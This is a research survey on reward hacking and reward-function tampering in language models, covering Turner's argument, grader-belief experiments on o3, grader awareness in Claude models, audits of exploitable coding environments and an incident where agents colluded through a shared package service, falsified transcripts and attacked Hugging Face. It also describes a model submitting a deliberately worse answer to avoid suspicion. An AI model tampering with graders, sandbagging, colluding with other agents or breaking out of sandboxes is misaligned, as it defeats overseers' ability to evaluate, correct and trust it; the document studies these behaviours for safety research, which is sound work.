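| Had training already rewarded tampering? | Not with a reward function | Possibly, depending on the flaws |
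| Test | A question with no available answer, in a folder with a mock reward function | Simulated tasks, often with a clear grader |
| Willingness to edit the reward function | 8 edits in about 33,000 trials | Present, but Anthropic's post gives no rate |

Suppose a 2026 model edited its reward function in a third of its trials, more than a thousand times the 2024 rate. That would not mean training had become a thousand times more likely to cause tampering. The newer model is better at finding and editing files, so it would succeed more often even if it were no more inclined to tamper. It has also had far more training in which cheating was rewarded.

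Differences between the tests may matter just as much. In the 2024 test, the user asked how many training episodes had taken place, and editing the reward function did not help answer that. Hacker-Opus misbehaved mainly when it could see what would score its work and how to affect it. The same model could therefore tamper often on one test and rarely on the other. A fair comparison would run both tests on both models and on their starting checkpoints.

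In the 2024 experiment, milder cheating led to tampering, but so rarely that the result might have seemed a curiosity. Hacker-Opus misbehaved often enough for researchers to study the behaviour across several kinds of test, so it is difficult to dismiss the risk as too rare to matter.

### If the edited score had counted

None of these studies followed a model from mild cheating to editing a live reward function, and then through further training on the altered score. Denison and colleagues used a mock reward function, McKee-Reid and colleagues never trained on the final task, and Taylor and colleagues trained models by imitation. Some of Hacker-Opus's training environments may have rewarded other kinds of tampering, but Anthropic describes the model's willingness to edit its reward function only from later, simulated tests.

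At the rate Turner gives, a training run as long as Kim and colleagues' would contain about 60 edits to the reward function, few enough that someone reading a small sample of transcripts could miss them.

These edits could also have an advantage that most of the exploits described earlier lack. Replacing the tests in a pass/fail task earns no more than an honest pass, but a model that rewrites the reward function can choose a higher number. Suppose that seven of eight attempts solve a problem and earn 1 point each, while the eighth edits the function that scores it and receives 1,000. The average is about 126 and the standard deviation about 330, which gives

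$$A_{\text{edit}} \approx \frac{1000-126}{330} \approx 2.6, \qquad A_{\text{honest}} \approx \frac{1-126}{330} \approx -0.4.$$

Training would then make the edit more likely and all seven correct solutions less likely. An even larger number would hardly change this, because dividing by the standard deviation limits the advantage of one attempt in a group of eight to about 2.6. A developer could prevent the effect by rejecting any score above the task's maximum. But the edited function could still return exactly 1, and the edit would then gain an advantage on every problem that some honest attempts failed.

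## Whether trained models aim at reward

If a model edits its reward function in a new situation without ever having been rewarded for doing so, an obvious explanation would be that it wants a high reward. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward does not by itself produce that desire. He revised part of the argument in December 2025, and researchers have since tried to measure how much models care about their graders.

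### Turner's argument

Turner starts with what reward does to a learner. He imagines a person eating pizza with friends. The taste of a bite triggers reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. These might include thinking that it would be fun to see friends, noticing that the shop was nearby, and following a routine for taking out a wallet.

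None of those thoughts was about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make the person care about reward. That would require the person to think something like "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" when deciding to eat. The brain would then strengthen that thought as well, and the person would more often act because they expected reward. Turner accepts that a learner can come to want reward in this way, but he denies that reward creates such thoughts automatically.

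A system that has never acted for the sake of reward therefore has no built-in reason to start. If Turner's rubbish-collecting robot works out what its trainer's button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it more interested in the button and less interested in rubbish. Because it judges plans by how much rubbish they put in the bin, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

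In a footnote, Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who helped him develop the idea, as saying that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. The robot would then interfere with the reward process without wanting reward, much like the current-reward agent that avoids the user to protect its present reward function.

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as a system that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, whether or not it has an internal concept of reward. He doesn't claim that learners are indifferent to reward, because he thinks most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He expects generally intelligent systems to care about reward somewhat, but not as their main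 motive.

Turner argues against the common reply that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. He points out that evolution selected for animals that passed on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that try to maximize the spread of their genes. He also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that accompanies it. For example, if an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training does not favor an agent that wants reward over one that wants to reach red objects.

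That second answer holds only when doing the task well also gets the most reward. In an environment where tampering gets more, an agent that pursues reward scores higher than one that pursues the task. Even then, training might produce a habit of replacing the tests rather than a desire for reward, since the habit gets just as much reward.

### Objections to the argument

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that reward is the target for many kinds of reinforcement learning. The clearest case is an agent that learns to predict reward and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Its designers wrote the search for reward into the program, so the agent can seek reward without having thought about it before. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that use no model of the environment.

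A planning agent pursues the reward it predicts. If rubbish in the bin preceded every reward it has received, it may have learned to predict reward from rubbish, and would then plan to collect rubbish. This way of predicting reward is the distal model in Cohen's argument, and Cohen needed several further premises to show that an agent would consider other models. So a planning agent is more likely to tamper than Turner's robot, but its design alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

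Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, so this objection does not apply directly to these models. Some critics say that language models optimize reward anyway, and that this is why Claude models hack their tasks. But policy-gradient training would also reinforce hacking in a model that never thought about reward, so the hacking does not show whether Claude models optimize reward.

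Another objection is that researchers keep training methods that earn high rewards and discard those that get stuck, so over the years they might arrive at methods that reliably produce reward optimizers, even if a typical method does not. This seems right but incomplete. If researchers compare methods on benchmarks where agents cannot tamper, they will favor methods that are good at the tasks, and these need not produce agents that would prefer the reward to the task.

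The most damaging objection to applying Turner's argument to language models is that they learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's robot has to discover its button, whereas a language model's pretraining text already describes graders, test suites and reward hacking. Some of the model's attempts may therefore include reasoning about the grader from the start, and training can reinforce it. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in one attempt in a hundred, and this raises its chance of passing from 50% to 60% because it works out what the tests are likely to check. The payoff gap for such reasoning is 0.1, so training makes it more common even if the model never tampers.

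### What Turner changed in 2025

Turner admitted in 2022 that he had not analysed how pretraining would affect his argument. In December 2025, he withdrew one of his original reasons for doubt. He had thought that a desire for reward could become a system's main goal only if it formed early in training, before the system knew that reward existed. He now accepts that this reasoning does not hold for language models.

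He also explained why he had come to consider reward optimization more likely. Pretraining text is full of the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue reward, and a model that considers itself a clever AI might behave that way. He had also come to think that it is fairly easy to give a language model any kind of priority, including pursuing reward, which a developer could simply tell it to do.

He kept his three main claims: that reward is not by definition a system's goal, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize their reward signal. The first two are about what reward is, so no experiment on a model's motives could refute them. He supported the third mainly by pointing out that the model in Anthropic's 2024 curriculum rarely edited its reward function.

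Turner warned against reading too much into a model's written reasoning. A model that writes that an action will earn a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else. The model contradicts his claim only if it wants reward for its own sake.

He made two predictions about what published research would fail to find. The first would turn out false if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's report or a credible replication showed a system trained by reinforcement learning that met all of these conditions:

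- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximize reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

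The second prediction would be false only if the first was false and there was evidence that the behaviour did not come from text about misbehaving AI. Researchers could provide this evidence by repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI, or by removing the stereotype of misbehaving AI from a model and finding that the behaviour remained. A credible analysis showing that reinforcement learning alone had produced the behaviour would also count.

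### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

As long as a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may want the grader's approval for its own sake or for some other end, such as avoiding changes to the model's goals.

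Much of the study concerns trivial choices of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension. Højmark and colleagues generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

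If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is the share of answers that use comprehensions. The first term is for the copy that has read that the grader wants comprehensions, and the second is for the copy that has read that the grader wants loops. If those shares were 90% and 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with the users would have a negative gap.

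The documents need two parties with opposite preferences because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials with a single party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it used comprehensions. A model that reads only about a grader might similarly infer that users want what the grader wants.

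Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into documents rather than the prompt because models often recognize a preference in the prompt as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because a grader would reward that. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favored the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the gaps for the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average. The original model already favored the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well, so the problem may be with the training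 rather than the measure.

### How the gap changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favor of the grader rose during the run. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. If the later versions had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

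The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on a task that involves keeping a promise, but uncertain on two other sets of tasks. All four versions come from a single training run without safety training, so the result does not directly apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish the work. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants tasks finished.

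| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promises about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Reading that the grader rewards finishing tasks made little difference, but reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a good score, so a developer who tested it under a grader that seemed to reward honesty could get a very misleading impression. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model has to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

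### A model trained to tamper

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to modify the test files that scored them, so this training had reinforced reward-function tampering. The figures show the average gap in favor of the grader on the choice between comprehensions and loops:

| Model | Before training | After training |
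|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Nothing in the style test resembles editing a test file, and the documents never mention the exploits the models had used. The GPT-OSS model therefore seems to have learned something broader than a specific exploit, at least for programming. Redwood had already judged that it learned to seek reward faster than Kimi did, which fits the difference in the gaps.

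However, the comparison is with the original models rather than with copies trained on the same tasks with tests they couldn't edit. The gap also rose during o3's training run, which wasn't meant to teach hacking, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for part of the increase. A control with secure tests would show how much of the increase comes from successful tampering.

The method has other weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the documents failed to instill the intended beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted its beliefs. The measure is most convincing for comparing versions of one model, because any bias in the documents is then the same for each version.

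### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic looked for signs of the same tendency when it tested Claude Opus 4.8 before release, and it reported the results in the model's *System Card* (2026). According to Højmark and colleagues' account of the findings, early versions of the model speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their work to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

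Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reports that researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether an environment was easy to exploit, and that the difference in activity grew during training. A summary by the firm Digital Applied (2026) says the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of exploitation, and describes 6% as actively exploitative. The 24% isn't comparable with the figure for Opus 4.8 because it comes from high-risk environments.

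A model can be aware of a grader without aiming to please it. Anthropic therefore suppressed the internal activity associated with the grader to see what changed. The model's training reward fell, so this activity does affect its behaviour. But the changes were mostly to habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. The activity was also weaker during ordinary work for users.

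Højmark and colleagues mention another case that does not fit a simple desire for a high score. An earlier model, Claude Mythos, gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Comparing the evidence with Turner's predictions

None of these results meets the conditions that would make Turner's first prediction false. The late version of o3 comes close in some respects:

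| Turner's condition | Evidence from o3's training run | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers reward to the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks | In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, 39–42% of attempts ended in an action aimed at the grader | No |
| Comes from standard reinforcement learning | Versions from a real training run, without safety training | Probably |
| Tries to influence the reward signal itself | Searched for grading scripts, read them and adapted its work to them | Not shown |

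The 87% figure from the promise task exceeds Turner's threshold, but the task doesn't make the model choose between finishing the work and getting the reward. The model believes that the grader rewards finishing the work, so it gets both by breaking its promise. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues give an example closer to Turner's definition. A user asked for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 answered "4", which matched what the grader rewarded but failed the user's task. However, this is one example that the researchers selected, and o3 responded to a description of the grader without changing it.

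Models that have learned to tamper can meet every condition except variety. Wu and Tang's Phi model replaced its tests in nearly every answer, but only on one kind of problem. The evidence from Hacker-Opus is also inconclusive, because Anthropic didn't report how often the model would edit its reward function.

Turner's predictions therefore still stand, but a model could be strongly reward-seeking without meeting his strict conditions. A model that always did what it thought its grader wanted, and never touched the grader, would fail the third condition. The 2026 results are stronger evidence against the broader impression many readers took from his essay, that reinforcement learning gives a model little reason to care about reward. In o3's run, the model's beliefs about its grader affected its behavior more as training went on, though most of the resulting behavior was gaming or harmless.

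### What a reward-seeker might want

Aiming at reward could mean trying to pass the tests, please the grader, get a high recorded score or raise the number used in the training update. A model that aims only to make the tests pass might edit them but would have no reason to forge the stored score. One commenter on Turner's 2025 revision thought o3 was like this, because it seemed to be trying to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended, but probably wouldn't overwrite the reward directly.

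Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends this to a family of motives. By analogy with reproductive success in biology, an AI system's fitness is its success at being what training strengthens and developers deploy. A *fitness-seeker* wants this success, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Training might favor such a motive because one simple goal works in every environment, whereas a habit such as hard-coding answers works only in some. The table applies Redwood's definitions of these motives, and of a schemer for comparison, to tampering.

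| Type of model | What it wants | When it would tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward in the current episode | When tampering raises that reward |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | High reward credited to its current action | When that action gets the credit |
| Deployment influence seeker | To shape how the AI behaves in use | When tampering makes this more likely |
| Schemer, which is not a fitness-seeker | Some long-term goal that influence would serve | When tampering helps with that goal |

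Suppose a reward-on-the-episode seeker found a bug that let it overwrite the number used in the training update. Redwood expects it to use the bug even if its tests had failed and the developers' records still showed a low score. An influence seeker might leave the bug alone, because developers who found out could discard the model. But it might use the bug if it expected to go unnoticed, since the false reward would strengthen the behaviour that produced it.

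The return on an action at step $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. When an episode has a single reward at the end, the first two types behave alike. They can differ under MONA, where an action-level seeker would have no reason to disable a sensor for the benefit of later steps.

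Redwood proposes *honest tests* for finding reward-seekers. The developers give a model full control of its own training inside an isolated computer, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about immediate reward should do so, even if it knows that the developers may then refuse to release it, but a schemer or an influence seeker has good reason not to.

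The model also has to believe the offer, and it might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Developers who train on failed tests could end up with a reward-seeker that distrusts such offers, or an influence-seeker that passes every test. Redwood therefore thinks that reward-seekers are probably noticeable at first, but that hurried developers could train away the warning signs and leave a more dangerous motive in place.

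### Two ways to end up with a model that tampers

Training can reinforce tampering in a model that doesn't want reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn always to skip difficult tests without ever thinking about how anyone scores it. They also point out the converse, that a reward-seeker can behave well for as long as good behaviour earns the best score. Neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other, and combining them gives four cases:

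| | Training has rewarded tampering | Training has never rewarded tampering |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not aim at reward** | Repeats tricks that worked, mostly in similar tasks | Has no special reason to tamper |
| **Reward-seeker** | Tampers where it has learned to, and looks for new ways | May tamper as soon as it sees that it can |

Preventing a model from tampering with its grader during training protects much less against a reward-seeker than against a learned habit of tampering, because a model could learn to care about graders from gaming them, or even from honest tasks where guessing what the grader checks helps. Training also can't directly remove this motive while the grader is correct, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores the same as a model that aims to do the task.

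Aiming at reward and tampering with it can each lead to the other. A model that searches for ways to raise its score should first succeed at tampering sooner than one that finds it only by accident. The GPT-OSS model also focused far more on its grader after training that had rewarded it for editing tests, although how much of that change was due to the tampering is uncertain.

Whether a system aims at reward matters for Turner's advice to keep the reward button away from it until it can foresee the effects of pressing the button. At that point, a robot that cares about rubbish would see that pressing the button threatens its goal, while a reward-seeker would see that pressing it is the easiest way to get what it wants.

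## How often real training environments let cheating pay

In most experiments so far, researchers chose or built environments that would reward cheating. How much ordinary training rewards cheating depends on how many of its environments have flawed graders. The kind of flaw determines whether training reinforces tampering or only gaming. Auditors have checked public programming tasks for such flaws, and several developers have described those they found in their own training runs.

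### Comparing suspect repairs with the real one

A patch that passes the tests may be correct, so an auditor needs a way to show that it is wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (June 2026, revised November 2026) runs each suspect patch alongside the reference fix, which the task's creators treat as correct.

A language model plays the attacker. It reads the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, then writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan runs the patches that the attacker is fairly confident in and discards any that repeat the reference fix. For the rest, another model writes a small program that calls the repaired code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which inputs the bug report describes. A task counts as hackable if some patch passes the tests but gives a different result from the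 reference fix.

Rajan tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs. The tests were the same for every attacker, so a hackability rate means little without knowing which attacker produced it. The last row is the fairest comparison because a policy in training doesn't see the reference fix. But a policy gets far more than three attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed.

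A bug can have several valid fixes, so a different result does not always mean the repair is wrong, and the last column is the safer measure. But some patches were clearly cheats. One changed its behaviour only when either of two particular test functions was running. Another applied a security setting only to the file names that appear in the test.

Running the patches also prevents false positives. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the reference fix, 31% of its "exploits" that passed the tests were that fix. The model may have reproduced the fix from its training data, or repairing the bug may have been the shortest way to pass the tests. The June version of the audit lacked this check and reported that 28.6% of tasks were hackable. For three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable, the only patch that passed was the correct repair.

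The 49 tasks come from only two software projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark rather than a training set. Rajan also had Sonnet 4 attack 16 usable tasks from R2E-Gym, which developers do use for training, and found between two and four of them hackable. A larger audit, which Rajan summarizes, covered 1,968 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands and found 323 of them hackable, or about 16%. A language model confirmed the exploits, and 49 environments were checked manually.

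### Wrong repairs that earned a reward

An attacker's success shows what the tests would let through, not what models submit when they are trying to do the task. Rajan therefore examined data that had already trained a model. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 repair attempts that its researchers had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open programming model. They had kept only attempts that passed the tests. Rajan took patches that differed from the reference fix, one per task from 12 software projects, and got usable results for 873 of them:

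- 60.7% gave a different result from the reference fix on at least one input.
- 19.4% did so on a case that the bug report describes.
- 6.9% were wrong repairs, in the judgment of a language model that reviewed the differences.

Most of the differences that the reviewing model did not count as wrong were harmless, such as changes in output order or format. A second model matched 56 of the 60 verdicts and marked another 32 patches as wrong, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of these cases, and the 12 projects were not a random sample. Rajan left out patches identical to the reference fix, about 7% of those extracted, so the share of wrong repairs among all rewarded attempts is probably slightly lower.

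Two other datasets gave lower figures. In training data from R2E-Gym, 16.7% of 485 patches differed from the reference fix on a case in the bug report, and the reviewing model judged 5.4% to be wrong. In a sample of 384 rewarded attempts from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, stricter checks confirmed nine wrong repairs, or 2.3%. The figure would be 4.4% if all the doubtful cases were wrong too. For two of the nine, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same software update, so a patch could earn the full reward without fixing the reported bug.

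These figures depend heavily on the standard of proof. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, Rajan confirmed that 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches were wrong, requiring three language models to agree on each one. Another audit, TestJack, did not have this requirement and rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, though it examined different models and attempts. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

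Some of the wrong repairs in the SWE-smith data were cheats. One checked for the random numbers the tests used and returned answers from a table. Others look more like ordinary mistakes, such as a repair that left a login service without some of its security checks. A grader that passes wrong repairs like these rewards the mistakes as well as the cheats.

Models learned from the SWE-smith and R2E-Gym data by imitation, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would have done with the same patches. In reinforcement learning, wrong repairs that pass the tests earn the same reward as correct ones, so they would become more common only if they were easier for the model to produce. But Khalifa and colleagues found that even a small share of cheats in imitation data can matter a good deal later.

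### What developers found in their own runs

Before 2026, outsiders mostly had to infer from finished models how often training environments rewarded cheating, as METR did with o3 in 2025. Developers have since described some of their environments.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Avalon-M1*. At the company General Reasoning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine copies, across 147 environments. Every one to three days, they searched 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions for signs of cheating, such as commands that read the grader's files or many sessions ending on exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the three highest-scoring pieces of work from each environment to see what that work did.

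During the run, 305 fixes were merged into 114 environment repositories. Many were unrelated to cheating. For example, 49 environments had faults that cut sessions short, and 34 had broken tests or gave wrong grades.

Where cheating was possible, it could earn much more reward than honest work. After Zarov and colleagues removed later versions of the code from OpenSWE, a set of program-repair tasks, the model downloaded the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The tasks may have differed between the two groups, but if this gap is typical, a filter that gave detected downloads no reward would have to catch about 91% of them before honest work earned as much on average.

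In another environment, the model had to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. The machine already had a working compiler, gcc. One agent ran gcc on all the practice programs and stored the results in a table. This scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt scored 289. In a third environment, the model had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score.

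In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of its language models, the recurring problem was also agents copying published fixes. For instance, an agent asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the fix there. Xiaomi removed leftover files and later project history, and blocked network access. During training, a grading model set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer.

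Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the training of both models, or below roughly 500 of the about 25,000 attempts in each training step. These hacks earned no reward, so the ones that matter for reinforcement are those the grader missed, which the 2% figure does not include.

Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026 because it was making new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated each flagged one only after a fix. The flags covered broken tasks and faulty settings as well as reward hacking, so the share that rewarded cheating may have been smaller. But Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments went undetected.

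A model can game even a reward for good conduct. In the Mythos Preview run that Anthropic rolled back by three days, the model had also learned to raise a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers.

### How much of this is tampering

Zarov and colleagues count the environments affected by each kind of flaw, which makes it possible to sort the flaws by the link in the causal chain that a model would alter:

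| Flaw | Environments | What exploiting it alters | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal the answer | 60 | Only the submitted work | Gaming |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Only the submitted work | Gaming |
| A forbidden tool does the work | 15 | Only the submitted work | Gaming |
| The solution can be recovered, or the grader trusts files that the agent can change | 14 | Usually the work, sometimes the grader's input or the stored score | Mostly gaming, some tampering |
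| The reward favors the wrong behaviour, such as more tool calls | 11 | Only the submitted work | Gaming |
| A table of stored answers passes | 2 | Only the submitted work | Gaming |

The counts add up to 118, although some environments appear in more than one row. Just over half the entries are leaked answers, and about a quarter are loose scoring, where the grader gives credit for constant answers, stored answers or the wrong behaviour.

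Tampering is possible only in the row with 14 environments, which is 12% of the entries. Zarov and colleagues do not count the tampering cases separately, but two of their examples fit. In one, a test program read its result from a reward file, so an agent could have forged the stored score by planting that file. In the other, a proof checker examined only the types of the definitions it relied on, so an agent could tamper with the input by rewriting their contents. Most of the cases in this row involve solutions left in project history or online, so tampering's share of the entries is probably well below 12%.

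The share is low even though the agents had administrator rights in their sandboxes and could rewrite almost any file there. In 25 environments, they probed the system that ran them, for example by trying to shut down its processes or by moving system libraries. Each of these disruptive actions ended the agent's own session, and the recorded cases don't seem to have earned any reward.

Rajan's attacks on four newer benchmarks had similar results. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 35 of 341 tasks, and the examples are nearly all gaming, such as a program consisting of a table of the 16 tested queries. The clear exception is a task that asked for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The submission switched off part of Lean's checking, which is reward-function tampering. On that benchmark, Rajan also asked the attacker specifically to attack the testing software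 and the reward files, but no other attack of this kind worked.

These sources suggest that tampering accounts for at most about a tenth of the known flaws, and probably less. In METR's runs of o3, the share could be as high as 38%, but those runs covered only a handful of tasks.

Audits may also be more likely to miss tampering than gaming. Rajan examines the final patch, so an agent could alter the testing software undetected if it left no trace in that patch. Even a small share of environments can have a large effect if one trick works in all of them, as the `run_tests()` experiments showed.

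### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

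Within hours, they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. So they looked for ways to replace the target program with one they could break into, falsify their transcripts, or interfere with the grading. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

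Working out the flag was gaming, because it didn't change the scorer or its inputs. Replacing the target or falsifying a transcript would be input tampering, and altering the grading process would be reward-function tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained commands that an agent had disguised as different ones. They never saw an agent succeed in swapping in a modified target.

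The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained the flag. Submitting a flag they had worked out themselves would apparently have been enough, and they tampered only because of this mistake. The result raises a concern about trying to prevent tampering by making graders harder to game, since a stricter grader can give a model that is determined to pass more reason to interfere with it.

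The incident also shows how a shared service can undermine isolation. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, but all of them could reach Artifactory, and a previously unknown vulnerability there gave them access to the internet. The incident does not show that training reinforced this behavior, because OpenAI was evaluating the models, so the scores did not update their weights.

Some earlier episodes did happen during training. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that, on May 8, had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had used a vulnerability in Artifactory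 to get online. The internal research model responsible for much of the July attack had been in training while this message board and internet access existed.

Training could therefore have reinforced the break-ins. If an agent used one to get a missing file and then completed its task, the update would have strengthened the break-in too. But OpenAI's timeline lists the agents' actions and not their rewards, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training incidents. Fetching a missing file also isn't reward tampering, because it doesn't change the grader. To show that training had strengthened the behaviour, researchers would have to measure it in successive versions of the model and compare the results with those from a run in which Artifactory was secure.

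Anthropic has done part of this for a different behaviour. Its models gained unauthorized access to real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, partly because they explained away evidence that the systems were real. When it later assessed the incidents, Anthropic looked for the same biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs and found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on. This is reasonable evidence that the environments did not directly reward biased reasoning, although Anthropic could not identify what had caused the biased reasoning.

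### Searching for exploits before training

A developer can look for flaws in advance by having a model attack the environments. Xiaomi's team used a "hack agent" that started from known exploits and searched for new ones. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the agent found many exploits the team had not seen in training. The team repaired the environments and ran the agent again, repeatedly finding more exploits, until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments.

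This is useful, but it shows only that one attacker failed. In Rajan's audit, the share of hackable tasks more than doubled when a stronger model attacked the same tests. Zarov and colleagues say that many kinds of flaw were first discovered in training sessions rather than in code reviews. They also found that 519 of 2,698 tasks in an open MiMo coding environment still had the original implementation on the project's main branch. It is unclear whether the hack agent had checked those tasks.

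### Repairing the tests

Rajan had a language model write extra tests to catch wrong patches that pass the existing ones. Of the new tests with a clear result, 61.9% failed on the reference fix. These tests contained errors such as a wrong file path, or required the opposite of the documented behavior.

A test like this does more damage than the gap it was meant to close, because only cheating can then earn a reward. Existing benchmarks have this problem. According to Rajan, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that reject correct solutions.

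A language model is also a poor judge of whether a repair worked. In one run, the judging model marked seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed, but when Rajan ran the new tests, only one had been fixed. The June version of the audit had relied on these verdicts and claimed that nine of eleven tasks were repaired.

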